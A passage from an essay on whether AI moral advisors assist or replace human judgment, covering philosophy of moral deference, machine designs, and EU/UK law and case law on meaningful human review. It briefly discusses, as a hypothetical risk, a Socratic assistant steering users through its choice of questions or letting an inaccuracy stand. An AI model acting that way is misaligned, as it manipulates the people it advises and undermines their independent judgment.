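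Howell thinks the fault lies in the person's character. According to Hills, Howell holds that virtue requires a person's feelings, motives, intuitions and beliefs to fit together. Someone who gives to the needy only because a trusted friend says she should may not feel moved to give, and her belief may have no connection with the rest of her moral outlook. Hills replies that the judgments people reach by themselves can be just as isolated, and that trusting someone else can be a first step towards a more integrated outlook. The doctor might tell the patient only because a machine said so, and learn from the patient's reaction why telling him mattered.

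### When it is better to defer

Hills concludes that deference usually falls short of the ideal but is not always wrong. She compares deferring to abstaining from alcohol. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one may do better to have none. Similarly, someone with poor moral judgment may do better to find a good adviser and do what the adviser says.

Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When the women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. The word "sexist" both describes and condemns, so this is a case of justified deference about a thick concept.

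David Enoch argues more generally in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people who rely on their own judgment when they know another source is more likely to be right expose others to a greater risk of being wronged. Suppose the doctor would judge wrongly in three out of ten conflicts like this one, and the source in one out of ten. Over ten conflicts, she would probably wrong two more people by relying on her own judgment. It would be hard to explain to them that she did so for the sake of her moral understanding. Enoch accepts that deference seems "fishy", a word Gopal Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* attributes to him, but he thinks it can still be justified.

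This is a strong argument when the doctor has good evidence that the source is reliable, but such evidence is hard to get for a contested value. Assessors who disagree about what integrity is will also disagree about how often a machine is right about it, and the kidney experiments showed that a model can agree with people in easy cases and differ from them in hard ones. The doctor could use her own hindsight instead. If she had often come to agree with the machine's advice after months of reflection, she would have some reason to trust it next time, though she would still have to ask whether the advice had been right or only persuasive.

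The reduction in risk could also disappear if everyone deferred. *Rage Against the Authority Machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) discusses Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral reasoning. Someone who never does so is free-riding on those who do, and can no longer notice when a priest, a parent or a philosopher is wrong. A doctor who defers to a good source may wrong fewer patients, but if all the doctors in a hospital defer to the same source, they will have trouble discovering its mistakes.

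Paulina Sliwa doubts that deference needs a special justification. She argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people constantly seek moral advice and that taking it often means relying on testimony. For example, a woman dividing an inheritance might ask a friend whether she is being unfair to her brother, knowing that her own interest could distort her judgment. If the friend says yes, she shouldn't ignore the answer just because she can't see the unfairness herself. Sliwa also points out that some of the examples that make deference look strange involve people who don't know whether it is wrong to kill the innocent. They do nothing wrong by asking, although their ignorance is alarming.

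Enoch and Sliwa show that it can be right to defer, but not that the judgment remains one's own. The woman with the inheritance asks her friend so that the friend's judgment can replace her own, which is biased. Replacing someone's judgment may therefore be distinct from assisting it without always being bad.

Sliwa also challenges Hills's account of understanding in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. An old nurse might always notice when a ward is treating someone cruelly but be unable to explain how she knows. She lacks several of the abilities on Hills's list, but most people would trust her moral understanding more than an articulate student's. If Sliwa is right, a hospital can't find out whether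 a judgment is a doctor's own just by asking her to explain it.

### An advisor that applies the user's own values

Philosophers have proposed or criticised three designs for machines that would improve moral decisions, and the designs leave very different amounts of work to the user. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe the first, an artificial moral advisor, in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. In their simplest example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the waste from each bin goes. The advisor would find out and tell her which bin to use.

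The user first tells the advisor what matters to her. She can choose criteria such as animal welfare or fair trade, or answer questions so that the advisor can work out her rules. She can also pick a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts have set up for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply. The advisor then gathers facts, estimates the consequences of each option and compares them with her criteria. It recommends the option that fits best and can rank the others. Experts would add basic filters so that the advisor never told anyone to kill or steal.

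Giubilini and Savulescu base their artificial moral advisor on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor tells the user what she ought to do given her own principles. This is a good reply to the argument against deference, because the user supplies the values herself and trusts the machine only about facts and consequences.

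The reply works for the cup because the user's criterion is clear and only the facts are missing. It works less well for the doctor. Suppose she ranks integrity first, her patients' welfare second and loyalty to colleagues third. The advisor can't compare her options without an account of what integrity requires. If integrity means holding to one's deepest commitments, the advisor has to determine whether she is more deeply committed to candour or to loyalty. If it means a sure grasp of one's real obligations, the advisor has to determine whether she may break her promise. It might then rank telling the patient today first and giving the colleague one more day second. The doctor provided the word "integrity" and its place in the ranking, but the machine chose which conception of integrity to use and set the criteria, which largely decided the answer.

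The advisor could first ask her to choose a conception. That would leave more of the judgment to her, but she would need to understand the alternatives, and the advisor would then be acting partly as a teacher.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that the user has too little to do. Once she has chosen her values, she only accepts or rejects the results. She need not understand how they follow from her values, so if the machine stops working, she may be no better at moral reasoning than before. They also think she is unlikely to question values that a reliable machine seems to confirm. In an earlier proposal with Hannah Maslen, Savulescu had conceded that a machine like this might encourage deference rather than deeper reflection.

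Giubilini and Savulescu expect that some of the advice will make people reflect. For example, an advisor set to utilitarian principles might tell a user to give most of her income to charity. She could decide that she ought to be more generous, give a third instead of a half, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu also want the advisor to suggest other values and courses of action. This makes the criticism from Lara and Deckers a little unfair, but it only helps when the advice surprises the user. The doctor who already leans towards telling the patient would get advice to do so and have no reason to look further.

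Liu, Moore, Webb and Vallor use moral psychology to raise a different problem in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022). They argue that the design wrongly assumes a user has a fixed set of values for the machine to learn, and that people are likely to respond to its advice in ways its designers don't expect. The doctor might put candour first while filling in a form at home, and loyalty first the next morning, when she sees her colleague looking exhausted. The advisor would hold her to the form. That could protect her from a moment of weakness, as a promise to herself would. But seeing her colleague may instead have shown her something the form left out, and the advisor can't tell which has happened from a list of her values.

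### A system that decides for the user

In the second design, which Lara and Deckers call "exhaustive" enhancement, the user contributes almost nothing. The designers build in a conception of morality that they consider valid, and the system works out what people should do. In the direct version, the machine makes people do it by controlling their behaviour, for example through a brain implant. In the indirect version, people can disobey, but the machine or a political system punishes them if they do.

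Few people defend anything this extreme, but Eric Dietrich went further and proposed that humans should make way for robots that would be morally better than they are. James Gips suggested more modestly that machines could guide human decisions because they are impartial, consistent and tireless.

Lara and Deckers raise five objections. The first is that people disagree about which moral theory the system should follow. Designers could instead use people's choices. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected these by asking over two million people about accidents involving driverless cars, but the answers varied significantly between cultures. The second objection is that designers make programming errors and hardware fails.

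Lara and Deckers's third objection is that a computer can't be a moral agent because it lacks emotional sensitivity. They imagine a man called Geoff who finds animals that look like mussels and is about to boil them when they say "cook me". Geoff might be so touched that he stops. Lara and Deckers think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels, because it can only rely on parameters specified in advance. This prediction now looks wrong, since a current language model would very probably treat a talking mussel as a reason to stop cooking. The objection now depends on why it should matter whether the model would also be touched.

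The fourth objection is that morality would stop developing. A system that settled every moral question in the nineteenth century would have preserved that century's views on slavery and women. Developers could update the system, but they would need a reason to change it. In the past, that reason often came from dissenters, and a system that punished disagreement would produce few.

The last objection is that people would lose their moral abilities through lack of use, which Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Landes and colleagues cite evidence that people who habitually use satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way. Moral skills could plausibly fade too, but the analogy with navigation can't show how fast they would fade or how much practice people would need to keep them.

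In the hospital, an exhaustive system would compare the scan with the original report, find the error and write to the patient, without the doctor having to decide anything. The patient would benefit greatly from learning the truth sooner. But neither doctor would have shown integrity, because nobody would have stood up for a judgment or kept a commitment. A hospital might reasonably accept that loss. Automatic disclosure of errors would take a difficult decision away from doctors who have reasons to avoid it, and most patients would probably approve. The case for an exhaustive system is much weaker when the question is whether the doctor may break her promise, since no fact in the patient's records could settle that.

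Volkman and Gabriels (2023) object in *AI Moral Enhancement* that such proposals treat AI as a "self-contained oracle" that is plainly better at morality than people. In their view, this assumes that people already know much of what they are still working out. A weak Go player can tell that a program is better than she is because it wins. An argument about integrity has no equivalent of winning, so people would have to recognise the oracle's superiority using the same moral judgment it was supposed to improve.

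### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose a third design, in which the machine gives no moral verdict. They call it Socratic because its role resembles that of Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas.

The user first says what she thinks she should do and why. The assistant then checks her factual claims against the evidence, points out words that have several meanings, and looks for contradictions and fallacies. It tells her how her view compares with the main ethical theories, common sense and the law. It can also use sensors to warn her when she is too tired or hungry to decide well. It mostly asks questions, such as "What do you mean with this word?" and "Is this your last reason?" She revises her view until she is ready to decide, and the assistant doesn't advise her on how to carry out the decision until then.

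Suppose the doctor says she must tell the patient because integrity requires honesty. The assistant could ask whether integrity also includes keeping her word, and whether she gave her colleague a deadline. It could ask whether she would report him if they had not both applied for the same post. It might point out that she has just worked a night shift. If she still decides to tell the patient, it could help her work out whom to inform first and what the patient will need to know about his treatment. By the end, she should be able to do most of the things on Hills's list for this case, because the conversation will have required her to do them.

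Lara (2021) claims in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that such an assistant, which he calls SocrAI, can be neutral about values. Its standards would concern only how well people argue, not what they conclude. But some of these standards are themselves moral views. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their judgments coherent. Many philosophers think there is no such criterion. They see honesty and loyalty as separate claims, with no higher principle to settle conflicts between them. A doctor who holds that view has not made a logical mistake. Lara and Deckers even say, when arguing against exhaustive systems, that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error.

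An assistant can also steer a user by its choice of questions, even if it never states an opinion. One assistant might begin by asking the doctor what exactly she promised, whether she has asked her colleague why he has waited, and how she would feel if someone broke a promise to her. Another might begin by asking what the patient is deciding this week without the facts, and who will tell him if she doesn't. All these questions are fair, but the doctor could easily finish the first conversation intending to wait and the second intending to phone the patient.

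Lara criticises "nudges" that exploit people's mental shortcuts to push them towards a particular choice, because they bypass a person's reasoning. Questions at least engage that reasoning, but he also suggests SocrAI might learn that it sometimes works better to let a user follow her argument to its end without pointing out an inaccuracy. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to win trust by matching its personality to the user's, and they expect its arguments to be harder to resist than a human's. These features could make it a very good teacher, or very effective at leading people to a conclusion they believe is entirely their own.

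The doctor can recognize and reject a plain verdict, but she may not notice that a machine's questions left out the patient. Human teachers steer their students in this way too, so the risk is a reason to test the Socratic design rather than abandon it. Researchers could give people the same dilemma with the questions in a different order and see whether their conclusions change. Volkman and Gabriels suggest using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought. The doctor could then hear questions from a defender of promises as well as from a patient's advocate.

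### Authority and inspiration

Landes and colleagues explain the difference between these designs by contrasting two ways to learn. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain herself. If he tells her, her knowledge depends on his reliability, whereas pointing only directs her attention. They call a machine an authority machine if users are meant to take its advice at face value, and an inspiration machine if it helps users make up their own minds. They classify the exhaustive system and the advisor that applies the user's values as authority machines, and the Socratic assistant as an inspiration machine.

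People can learn by inspiration from a source that knows nothing about the matter. In another of their examples, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. A language model can help the doctor in the same way, even if it has no beliefs, no moral experience and no understanding of hospitals. If its output mentions that the patient may be choosing a treatment this week, she can see for herself that this matters. Learning this way doesn't require proof that the machine is a moral expert.

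But Sonja would usually ignore Rahij's joke, whereas she would check her figures if a colleague trained in statistics asked about them. An inspiration machine therefore has to be credible enough for users to take it seriously, but not so credible that they stop thinking. Landes and colleagues regard this as the main practical difficulty, because accepting an answer is less tiring than thinking through a moral question.

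They also point out that the grammar of the output doesn't determine which kind of machine it is. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but a user may take it as an instruction. A flat assertion can also inspire her if she treats it as something to examine. They are therefore too confident in saying that the Socratic assistant avoids the risk of deference by using dialogue. A doctor who believes the assistant knows the answer can look for it in the questions and defer to what she finds.

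Lara and Deckers's claim that a Socratic assistant would make people morally better is untested. They define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, but the assistant mainly improves their reasoning. Lara and Deckers admit that it can't directly correct the motives that stop people from acting well, and hope that good arguments will change those motives indirectly. But a doctor, for example, may understand perfectly why she should tell a patient the truth and still say nothing because she is afraid of her colleagues.

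### A verdict that comes with reasons

Howell's application returns only an answer, but a language model usually adds an explanation. Suppose it tells the doctor that she should speak to her colleague this afternoon and tell the patient by tomorrow. It gives the reasons that the patient needs the facts for his treatment and that her promise gave the colleague a chance to speak but did not permit silence. With these reasons, the answer is no longer pure moral testimony, and Hills sees nothing wrong with taking advice that one critically assesses.

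Whether the doctor escapes the argument against deference depends on what she does with the explanation. She might recognise at once that her promise never covered indefinite silence. The machine has then helped her as Rahij did by pointing at the window, and the judgment is hers even though the machine reached it first. But if she skims the explanation, feels reassured that there is one and does what it says, she has deferred about the reasons as well as the verdict. She knows why she should tell the patient in the sense that she could repeat the reason, but she has not shown that she could do much else on Hills's list.

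A second case would show whether the doctor understood the machine's explanation or only repeated it. Suppose that a month later another colleague makes a harmless error, and the patient has said he wants to hear only about things that affect his care. If she understood the first explanation, she can see that its main reason is now much weaker. If she didn't, she will either apply it anyway or have to ask the machine again. She can also test herself when she first gets the advice, by covering up the verdict and seeing whether the reasons lead her to it, or by asking the model for the best case for waiting. A fluent model could make that case well too, so she would then have to decide which reasons are better.

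For this purpose, the model's stated reasons only need to be good, and the doctor needs to see that they are. Whether those reasons led to the model's verdict matters little here, though it matters to someone who must answer for a decision, such as a judge. If the reasons are bad but persuasive, the doctor will misunderstand her situation, but an eloquent friend could mislead her in the same way.

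So the line between seeing reasons and accepting a verdict on trust is principled, but it can't be used to sort products into those that assist and those that replace, because the same output can do either, depending on the reader. A person can also do both within one decision. The doctor may see clearly that her promise had limits and take it on trust that those limits outweigh her loyalty to a colleague. An outsider who has only the transcript of the conversation can't easily tell these cases apart, which is a problem for a hospital or a court that wants to know whether a person was really involved. Studies of users are needed to find out how often people read and test the reasons.

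In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on these questions, and if asked directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic also warns against false balance and wants Claude to support people's independent thinking. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on an AI as they rely on a good doctor, provided their trust depends on whether the AI deserves it. This is close to Enoch's position that deference can be justified when the source is reliable.

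In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to respond to moral questions by giving relevant context, including laws and social norms, and by outlining the notable views and how widely people hold them. The models should say clearly that some things, such as violations of fundamental human rights, are wrong.

Neither company asks for a purely Socratic assistant or for an advisor that only applies the user's own values. Their documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. The doctor's question falls somewhere between abortion and human rights violations, since it is a private dilemma on which thoughtful people could disagree. Under OpenAI's approach, she might get a fair summary of the case for telling the patient and the case for keeping her promise. That would help her choose a conception of integrity, but she may already know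 both sides and want to know which is stronger. Anthropic's text seems to leave Claude more room to say which is stronger, and she would then have to decide how much weight to give its opinion.

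## Tests for who made a decision

Nobody can directly observe whether a manager saw the reasons for a verdict or took it on trust. Institutions therefore tend to say that a machine assists as long as a person decides, which looks easier to check. Engineers have described how people and machines can share a task, and legislators and courts have written tests for whether a person really took part.

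### Scales of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels at which a computer can share a task with a human operator. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
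4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform her.
10. It acts without any regard to her.

The levels are useful for designing a cockpit or a power station, where people need to know who has control at a given moment and who can stop the machine. But they don't show who made the judgment, because they rank only who acts.

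Suppose the hospital's software labels replies to complaints and a manager has to approve each label, which is level 5. The scale gives the same level to a manager who reads the letter and thinks about it for ten minutes before clicking "approve" and to one who approves 200 labels an hour.

The order of the levels can also be misleading, because a machine may do more of the interpreting at a lower level than at a higher one. At level 7, a committee might spend a month deciding what the hospital means by empathy, then write detailed criteria and test them on difficult letters. The software then only applies these criteria to label the remaining letters, and reports the results. At level 4, a manager deciding whether the junior doctor acted with integrity when she reported her colleague might adopt the machine's single suggestion without opening her file, which leaves all the interpreting to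 the machine.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. This is an improvement because it accounts for how a machine can shape a decision before anyone chooses. If the software summarises the doctor's file and omits that she signed her report, the manager may reach the wrong verdict even though he makes the choice himself. However, none of the four stages covers choosing a conception of the value. The operator of an undersea vehicle rarely needs that step, because the meaning of a goal like reaching the seabed is usually clear.

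### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process and saying that she decides.

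The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

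The Court held that the score could itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by describing the score as only preparatory. The applicant would then have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Anyone who thinks people are owed reasons when they lose something would consider that gap a serious fault.

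On this test, a score assists the lender if it is one consideration among others, and replaces the lender's judgment if it plays a determining role. The evidence was that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", according to the German court that referred the case.

An investigator can find such a pattern in the records without asking any loan officer what she was thinking and without knowing which applicants deserved a loan. The same method could therefore work for contested values. If the hospital bought empathy scores for its staff and refused promotion to nearly everyone with a low score, the score might well count as the decision, even though a manager had signed every refusal.

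But this pattern can have different causes. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may never look beyond the score, or they may study each application and find that the score is usually right. The Court did not have to distinguish these cases, because it was asked about a lender assumed to rely strongly on the score. Nor did it say how many refusals would be too many. A bank could formally satisfy the test by telling its officers to approve ten low-scoring applicants in every hundred, chosen with little thought.

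Regulators also enforce Article 22 in simpler cases. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has since changed the practice and appealed the fine. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the regulator's view that human review counts only if it is effective and can change the outcome. Since the regulator found the decisions fully automated, the case did not test how effective human review has to be.

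Article 22 of the GDPR may change. EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

### Preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

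The EU's AI Act of 2024 draws a different line. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as evaluating employees or deciding who gets public benefits, and attaches duties to them that do not apply yet. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes this classification if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One of four conditions must also hold. The system must be meant to:

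- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, give examples. Sorting documents into categories counts as a narrow procedural task, and editing the language of a finished draft counts as improving completed work. After a teacher has given marks, software may check whether they depart from her usual pattern. Preparatory tasks include indexing files and translating documents.

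The evidence here is mostly about the system's purpose. A provider that thinks its system qualifies for the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market. That document is easier to check than a reviewer's thoughts, but the provider has an interest in describing its product as preparatory. The Court was worried about this description in the SCHUFA case.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. A program that scored the junior doctor's integrity for a disciplinary panel would therefore be high-risk even if it were called a briefing tool.

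Translation is a harder case because it looks preparatory but can change the tone of a text. Suppose the hospital uses a model to translate replies that its staff wrote in other languages. A warm reply could sound cold if translated literally, or a curt one kind if translated fluently. The manager would then judge the empathy of the translation rather than that of the original reply. Whether a task is preparatory depends on what the later assessment is about, and when tone matters, almost any work on the text affects the assessment.

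The Act allows high-risk systems, and it can exempt a system without establishing that the system leaves people's judgment intact. It comes closer to distinguishing assistance from replacement in recital 61, which concerns courts. Under the recital, AI tools may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, are still high-risk. Only systems that give purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, are not.

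Recital 61 treats assistance as risky too, which makes sense if a judge's research affects what she decides. But recitals do not create binding duties by themselves, and this one does not explain how much a person must do for an activity to be human-driven. A judge who receives a complete draft ruling, corrects two dates and signs it has taken the final step, but no one can tell whether she drove the decision without knowing what she read and considered beforehand.

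### Meaningful involvement in UK law

After Brexit, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, and section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later rewrote Article 22. Under the new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

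The UK also changed when solely automated decisions are lawful. In the EU, such a decision is unlawful if it has significant effects, unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is now generally lawful if the organisation informs the person affected and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A UK employer therefore has less to lose by admitting that software made a decision, and perhaps less reason to appoint a reviewer for show.

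The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed an interpretation in draft guidance and consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May (ICO 2026). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft says that the person deciding needs genuine authority, an understanding of what the system's output is based on, and the power to question or reject it. It also says that rubber-stamping a recommendation is not enough. The ICO must also write a formal code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, that code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

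An organisation could use job descriptions, training records and a log of overruled recommendations to show that it meets these criteria. But a reviewer can have authority and understanding without using them. A senior manager may know exactly how the software works and be free to reject any label, yet approve everything because she wants to go home. Earlier advice from regulators, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), went a little further, saying that reviewers should check the system's recommendations and not "routinely" apply them. But a diligent reviewer who checks a very accurate system will also apply its recommendations most of the time.

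A person may also review the wrong stage of a process. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), warns that organisations which misidentify the real decision can easily be wrong about whether a person was involved at the right point. For example, if software rejects 290 of 300 job applicants and a manager carefully interviews the other ten, she has made a decision about those ten, but nobody has considered the 290.

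This seems to be common. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO talked to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as supporting decisions, though there was often no meaningful human involvement. Thirty employers are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole country, but they do show that an employer's description of its software is poor evidence of what the software does.

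The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision that an officer could reject would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if she had never rejected one. For everyone else, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement. These regulations could in principle make a cursory check count as meaningful.

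Another complaint is that so much depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that its guidance addresses an "extremely narrow area", because it covers only significant decisions without such involvement. If a reviewer does just enough to count as meaningfully involved, these rules don't apply, even if the software heavily influenced her. But LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, notes that other duties of review and transparency often still apply, especially in the public sector.

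### The judge who would have given the same sentence

The problem arose in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The state had charged Eric Loomis with taking part in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk program that Angwin and colleagues criticised for its errors about Black defendants. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

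Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The makers of COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate, and the scores described groups of similar offenders rather than him. He also objected that the program took account of his sex.

The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that contain the scores must carry warnings, for instance that the method is secret and that some studies have raised doubts about how the program classifies minority offenders.

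Assistance here means that the sentence could stand without the score. The evidence for this is the judge's explanation. In Loomis's case, the judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his view and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, since the file also contained Loomis's criminal history and record under earlier supervision, and the judge had treated the shooting as relevant to the sentence.

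But it is hard for a judge to know what he would have decided without seeing the score. It may have changed how he read the rest of the file, so that an old offence looked like part of a pattern rather than something Loomis had put behind him. Any judge can also formally meet the requirement by listing other factors, because nearly every criminal file contains some. An appeal court can check that those factors are in the file and would justify the sentence, but that doesn't show that they led to it.

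Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Considering and relying differ in ordinary life, since someone can consider a friend's advice and then reject it. But if she follows the advice, an observer needs to know more to tell whether she relied on it.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

The legal scholar Ben Green objects to the assumption behind most of these rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee automated systems in government. Some restrict decisions made without any person, some emphasise that officials can disagree with the machine, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful.

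Green's first criticism is that the available evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and don't necessarily improve when someone explains the machine's output to them. The second is that the policies make this failure harder to see. A government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

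Suppose a benefits agency is offered a program that decides 80 of every 1,000 claims wrongly. The agency wouldn't let the program run alone, but accepts it because an official will review every decision. She catches 20 of the 80 mistakes, so the agency now makes 60 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, each signed by a human. If officials working without the program used to make 40, relying on human review has led the agency to make more mistakes, even though the reviewer's work was useful.

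Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and approve or reject it.

This is much better than trusting a job title. It would also fill a gap in the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. A reviewer may know about that tendency and still give in to it, so an agency should test whether she does. But Green's criticism is strongest when oversight is used to justify adopting a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. If the system is already good enough to run alone, a reviewer who catches a quarter of its mistakes is a benefit.

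Poor oversight also doesn't show that the reviewer failed to judge. She may have thought hard about every claim and been wrong. To find out whether the machine replaced her judgment, an investigator has to look at how her decisions depended on its output.

### Delegation as a pattern of behaviour

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, offer a definition that does this. In their terms, a person delegates to an AI system when she adopts its recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision and at least one of three things is true:

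- she does little to verify it independently;
- she makes little comparison with alternatives;
- she deliberates less.

Asking for background information is not necessarily delegation, but acting on the answer may be.

The definition covers people whom the legal tests don't cover. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague is not subject to an automated decision, and she takes the final step herself, but she could still have delegated the judgment. The definition also covers someone who rejects the machine's advice but accepts its account of the problem, because it includes framings. If a model's output presents the doctor's choice as one between loyalty and ambition, she may choose loyalty without ever considering what the patient needs.

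Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose measuring delegation by whether people adopt an AI recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view, expert advice or an alternative presented by a researcher. Researchers could also record how long people compare options, how much they search for other information, whether they ask for second opinions and whether they are willing to justify the decision in their own words.

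These measures are practical and don't require anyone to know the correct verdict, but they can mislead. A person who adopts a recommendation that conflicts with her earlier view may have learned from good advice. An experienced nurse may recognise a sound recommendation in ten seconds, while a nervous beginner may spend an hour on it and then follow it because she is afraid to disagree. The measures are most useful together. A reviewer who changes her verdict, spends no time on the file and can't explain the change has very probably delegated the decision.

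Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most existing studies cover people's intentions, willingness or reported use, which do not establish that delegation in their sense is widespread. They also do not regard delegation as always harmful, since some people use AI advice because they cannot afford a professional.

### Eighteen changed verdicts

An invented example shows how an institution could investigate a single reviewer. A hospital has written a guide under which its replies to complaints pass if they identify the particular harm the patient described. A machine labels 100 replies "pass" or "fail", and a reviewer makes the final decision on each.

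The hospital first has her judge the replies without the machine's help, and she disagrees with the machine about 20 of them. A few weeks later, she judges the same replies with the machine's labels and explanations in front of her. This time she disagrees about only 2, having changed her judgment on the other 18.

Those 18 changes could be a very good sign. Perhaps the machine pointed to a sentence on the second page where the writer mentioned the nine-hour wait, and she realised that she had missed it. The changes could also mean that she stopped reading once the labels appeared. The rise in agreement from 80% to 98%, the signatures and her authority to disagree would be the same in both cases.

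The hospital can partly distinguish these cases by planting mistakes. It takes ten other replies, gives each the wrong label with a plausible explanation, and mixes them into the reviewer's next batch. For example, a reply that never mentions the patient's complaint about her medication is labelled "pass". If the reviewer catches 9 of the 10, she is evidently checking the labels against the letters, which makes it more likely that good reasons persuaded her in the 18 cases. If she catches only 1, she is approving almost anything, and the earlier changes look like rubber-stamping.

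The hospital would have to take some care with this test:

- It should use copies of old letters, so that a missed error does no harm to anyone.
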